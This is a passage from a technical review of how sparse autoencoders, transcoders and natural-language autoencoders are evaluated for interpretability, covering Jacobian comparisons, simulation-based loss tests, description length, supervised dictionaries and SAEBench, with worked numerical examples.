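Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the matching latents also account for most of what a transcoder gets right about the MLP's computation. They compared Jacobians, which describe how a small change in each coordinate of a layer's input affects each coordinate of its output. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The matching latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the others reached only about 0.05. In the late layers, pruned neurons without any correction matched or outperformed the full transcoder. This test covers only small changes, so a latent could still be useful for predicting what happens when researchers switch it off entirely.

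Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only latents that match neurons appear reliably in repeated training runs. This holds fairly well for TopK transcoders. In two transcoders with 262,000 latents each, trained with different random seeds, about 20,400 latents appeared in both, and 12,600 of those matched neurons. But a JumpReLU transcoder of the same size had 67,000 latents that appeared with both seeds and only 13,000 that matched neurons. At least 54,000 reliable latents therefore matched no neuron, and they do not explain these. Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU, so it would be premature to dismiss all their latents that don't match neurons.

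Their study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar doubt. Earlier work had traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero lowers its accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 latents write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely match the neurons and 24 match them less well. Removing the latents had these effects:

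| Latents removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| 24 weaker matches | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 weaker matches alone has no effect, but removing them along with the others lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the others alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer from the first result that the weaker matches are artefacts of incomplete training. But the weaker matches seem to supply some of the same information as the others, so the model can do without either group more easily than without both.

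### Keeping every neuron explains nothing

Keeping all of an MLP's neurons gives no reconstruction error, a KL divergence of zero and a replacement score of 1, because the model is unchanged. In Gemma 3 4B, this means accounting for about 348,000 activations per token, and a complete list of them is no easier to understand than the model itself.

Neurons' coverage is therefore comparable with a dictionary's only when the set of neurons is sparse. Keeping 64 neurons in every layer of Gemma 3 4B leaves about 2,200 per token, and this set preserves the model's predictions well only with the trained correction. Arora and colleagues avoid the correction by keeping all the neurons running and selecting a few hundred for one task. Their circuits show which neurons matter for that task but don't give a sparse account of what the model does on other text.

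Researchers can use both kinds of unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders whose latents started with the same input directions as the neurons, plus a little random noise. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of the latents still had an input direction similar to a neuron's after training (a cosine similarity above 0.5), compared with 11% after a random start. These transcoders reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead latents. A latent that starts from a neuron can still learn to respond more selectively, and its resemblance to the neuron makes it easier to check against the original model.

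## Can one measurement combine readability and coverage?

Unit scores and coverage come from separate tests, and weighting the scores by dominance still leaves out the reconstruction error. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a dictionary can pass only if it is both readable and accurate.

### Running the model on descriptions

The most direct test replaces a model's real activations with ones reconstructed from the descriptions and measures how much the original model's loss rises. As in simulation scoring, a second language model (the simulator) predicts each latent's activations from its description. The dictionary's decoder then turns these predictions into the vector that replaces the real activation. The loss rises when a description is bad, because the predictions are wrong, and when the dictionary lacks a concept, because no latent represents it.

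Bricken and colleagues suggested this in 2023 but thought the simple version too expensive. They estimated that testing 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000, for about 410 million predictions at 0.003 to 0.006 cents each. A proper test needs many passages.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran a version that takes less computation on GPT-2 small, using token patterns instead of sentences as descriptions. For each passage that activates a latent, a program finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace without losing that activation. This produces patterns such as "can't" followed by any token and then "stop". The patterns fit some latents much better than others, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another.

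Gao and colleagues multiply each predicted activation s by a constant for that latent,

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

where a is the true activation. This is the constant that makes the average squared difference between a and cs as small as possible, and it matters most for vague descriptions.

Suppose a dictionary has three latents whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each fires on 10 of 100 tokens, with an activation of 2. The descriptions of the first two are exact. The third latent fires on "bank" in financial news, but its description is "financial news", which also fits 40 other tokens. In a balanced detection test, the third description would score 0.78, and the dictionary's average would be 0.93.

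| What goes into the model for the third latent | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| True activation | 0 |
| Prediction from the description | 160 |
| Prediction multiplied by c = 0.2 | 32 |
| Zero | 40 |

One vague description makes the output worse than setting all three latents to zero, which gives an error of only 120. To see the effect on the loss, suppose that without the third latent the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and that each unit of the latent's activation adds 1 to the wrong token's score. A false activation of 2 cuts the right token's probability to 0.55. Scaling reduces the false activation to 0.4, so the probability falls only to 0.86. But scaling also leaves the latent at 0.4 on the ten tokens where it should be at 2, so the vague description is only slightly better than none.

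In the experiment, the pattern descriptions explained more of GPT-2 small than a baseline of bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. Larger dictionaries with fewer active latents did best. Dictionaries with more active latents would have done better on reconstruction alone, but the patterns fit them less well.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran the test with English descriptions. They trained a transcoder for one MLP of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token. Llama 3 8B then predicted every latent's activation on the last token of 10,000 passages, a total of 327 million predictions.

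The main problem was false alarms. A simulator that correctly identifies 99% of the inactive latents still wrongly activates about 330 of them on every token, ten times the number that are really active. The simulator actually identified around 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose therefore adjusted each latent's predictions to have the same distribution as its true activations. This removed most of the false alarms but also many correct predictions.

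Even after this correction, the loss was about the same as with the transcoder's output set to zero. It matched the loss of a Pythia checkpoint with 10% to 15% of the full training, whereas the transcoder with its true activations matched a checkpoint with 25%. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

The descriptions still contained some information. Those with higher detection scores led to fewer false alarms and misses, and the rewritten model beat deletion when the correction used the actual distribution of activations instead of an estimate. A stronger simulator than Llama 3 8B might do better, but it couldn't recover details that a description leaves out.

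A dictionary of single-token latents could do well on simulation without explaining much. A latent that "fires on the word 'bank'" is easy to simulate exactly, and one such latent for every token would reproduce everything that depends only on the current token. Gao and colleagues' bigram baseline guards against this. A description such as "fires when the next word will be a city" is a harder case. The simulator can predict this latent only by working out the next word itself, so the loss would be low while that step remained unexplained. Parts of a dictionary that need no description can also lower the loss, such as the direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output in Paulo and Belrose's transcoder.

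### Descriptions without a dictionary

A newer method describes each activation as a whole instead of using latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a short text and another to turn the text back into the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English. The score is how much of the variance in the original activations is explained by those rebuilt from the text, so a description and its coverage get a single number.

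The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Earlier training of both models on Claude's summaries of the text had already given 0.3 to 0.4. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the generated text to be readable or true, although a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the generated texts often get the theme right and the details wrong, such as naming a king whom the passage never mentions.

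A text can also identify an activation without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently. Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at detecting what the same activations contained. Identifying one of 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of information, so the passage's topic and last word might be enough.

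There is also evidence that the texts contain real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged properties such as the age group of a blog's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the blog itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one description and used the difference to steer Claude Opus 4.6. About half the time, this changed the rhyme the model wrote. But a reconstruction score doesn't show which claims in a text are true.

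### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code. Imagine sending a model's activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message has to state which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how active it is, which takes B bits. The description length per token is then at most about

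$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per activation, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 coordinates of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits.

The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of its message at 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. At 2,006 bits, the SAE's message is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin, and it leaves out 7% of the variance while the other two lose nothing.

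Ayonrinde and colleagues deal with reconstruction error by comparing only dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. One could also count the bits needed to correct the error. Suppose a concept has no latent, and each time it occurs the message corrects all 768 coordinates at 2 bits each, or 1,536 bits. With a latent for the concept, each occurrence would take about 22 bits. If the concept occurs on 1% of tokens, adding the latent saves about 15 bits per token. If it occurs on one token in a million, the saving is 0.0015 bits per token, and it takes about 3.6 million tokens to offset the 5,376 bits needed to add the latent's direction to the decoder. Description length therefore penalises missing latents, but like the average loss it gives rare concepts very little weight.

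Splitting also increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent, by one each time the number of latents doubles. For the GPT-2 dictionary, one doubling adds 65 bits per token, so L0 would have to fall from 65 to about 62 to offset this.

A more exact count uses how often each latent fires. If a latent fires with probability p, stating whether it is on takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

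bits. Suppose 10% of objects are blue and 10% are square. A dictionary could have one latent for each property, or it could have three latents, for blue squares, other blue objects and other squares.

| Share of objects that are blue squares | Latents | L0 | Bits per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | blue, square | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | three separate cases | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | blue, square | 0.20 | 0.94 |
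| 8% | three separate cases | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The split always lowers L0, but it shortens the message only if blue squares are common enough to justify a separate latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose this rule for telling useful splits from useless ones.

The method handles absorption less well. Suppose 10% of texts mention animals, and half of those mention birds. Encoding the "animal" and "bird" latents takes 0.755 bits per text if the "animal" latent fires on birds too, but only 0.573 bits if it stays off for birds, so absorption gives a shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that includes information about birds only when the "animal" latent fires, which suits dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy, such as Tree SAEs. This code takes 0.569 bits, less than 1% below the figure with absorption.

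Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, the one with the shortest messages had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments of digits. The result is encouraging, but strokes seem natural partly because we know how people write digits.

A dictionary could have a short description length even if nobody could understand its latents, because description length measures the message sent to the decoder, not the English descriptions of the latents. The information count that Bricken's team tried had the same weakness. Ayonrinde and colleagues add the requirement that people can understand each latent separately. This rules out very little, because they regard any ordinary linear decoder as meeting it, and even the raw coordinates of the activation meet it.

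*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats accuracy and conciseness as two of several separate virtues of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who wrote it, favour compact proofs, which are formal guarantees about a model's performance on a task. A better understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof, and the guarantee must still account for whatever the explanation misses.

### Comparing with a dictionary made for one task

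Another approach is to pick a task that researchers already understand and build the dictionary that an SAE ought to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that repeats, and which comes first.

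For each value of an attribute, the supervised dictionary has one direction. The direction for "Mary" as the answer is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where a is the output of a model component, such as an attention head. Adding the overall average and the three directions that apply to a sentence gives its reconstruction.

Makelov and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other, which averages about 3.3. They ran three tests:

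- **Sufficiency** is the share of this performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If it falls to 3.0, sufficiency is 0.91.
- **Necessity** measures whether the model fails without the reconstruction. The researchers keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error. Suppose performance is 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the error added. The error then supplies 0.6 of the 3.0 points that the average lacks, and necessity is 0.8.
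- **Control** measures whether swapping one latent for another changes one attribute, such as the answer from "Mary" to "Anna", and has the same effect on the model's prediction as the activation from a sentence that really contains "Anna".

SAEs trained on ordinary web text did poorly on sufficiency and necessity, although many of their latents had clear meanings in this task, with F1 scores above 0.8. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task did well on both. For control, the standard SAE design was much worse than the supervised dictionary even after training on the task, while TopK and Gated SAEs came close. SAEs also tended to favour concepts with large activations and to split single concepts into many latents, so a small but important attribute could go missing, or there might be no single latent to swap.

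Makelov and colleagues point out that a dictionary could score well without separating the three attributes at all. With about 100,000 latents, it could have one for every combination of attributes. Each latent would have an exact description, the reconstruction would be nearly perfect, and swapping one latent would make any change correctly. To detect this, they also measure how much of the reconstruction the swap removes. In this dictionary the swap would remove all of it, compared with about a third if each attribute had its own latent and the three contributed equally.

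Their tests used sentences built from templates, and they need a well-understood task and someone to choose the attributes. Karvonen and colleagues tried to automate such tests in *SAEBench* by removing or editing latents tied to labelled concepts. Chanin later checked two of these tests on artificial activations and included a perfect dictionary made from the true directions and activations. On Spurious Correlation Removal, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored the perfect dictionary. The other test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work. At the standard setting, its scores barely correlated with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions.

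### Reporting several measures

Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single ideal measure exists, and *SAEBench* reports eight measures separately rather than combining them into one score. The eight are detection scores, loss recovered, how well a few latents identify a concept, absorption, and four tests that remove or edit information, including one that tries to remove the model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

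Reporting several measures side by side shows trade-offs that a single measure would miss. Among seven designs, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, and their lead grew as the SAEs got larger, but they did slightly worse on the older measures of reconstruction.

The weakness is that someone promoting a dictionary can choose which measures to emphasise. If two dictionaries are equally good and the winner on each of eight measures is random, a given dictionary will win on at least six about 14% of the time. This is roughly what happens with similar dictionaries. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, the rankings from different measures were almost independent, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. For very different designs, the correlation was 0.44.

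Chanin also ran the tests five times on the same SAE to see how much their scores vary by chance. Two detection scores from single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the SAEs' lead of 0.010 over the ten most active neurons. When a single latent has to identify a concept, the smallest reliable difference drops from 0.035 on the original test, which uses five datasets, to 0.004 on a newer version with 113 datasets and better-tuned classifiers.

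### Figures that make a claim checkable

A claim that a dictionary explains a layer needs only a few figures, as long as they all come from the same dictionary and the same kind of text. The values here are invented:

| Figures to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of latents, L0, and share of latents left out of scoring | 32,768; 32; 15% |
| Average detection score, and the score for a dictionary trained on a random model | 0.80; 0.70 |
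| Loss of the intact model, with the dictionary, and with the layer's output deleted | 3.00; 3.10; 3.40 |
| Loss with activations predicted from the descriptions | 3.36 |

The first two rows let a reader judge how much a high average means. The three losses in the third row are more useful than loss recovered alone because they also show how bad the baseline is. In this example, the dictionary recovers 75% of the loss, but its descriptions recover only 10%. The last figure takes the most computation to obtain, but researchers can reduce this by predicting activations on only one token per passage, as Paulo and Belrose did.

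Supporting the claim that one latent detects a particular concept also requires measuring the share of independently labelled examples of that concept on which the latent fires.
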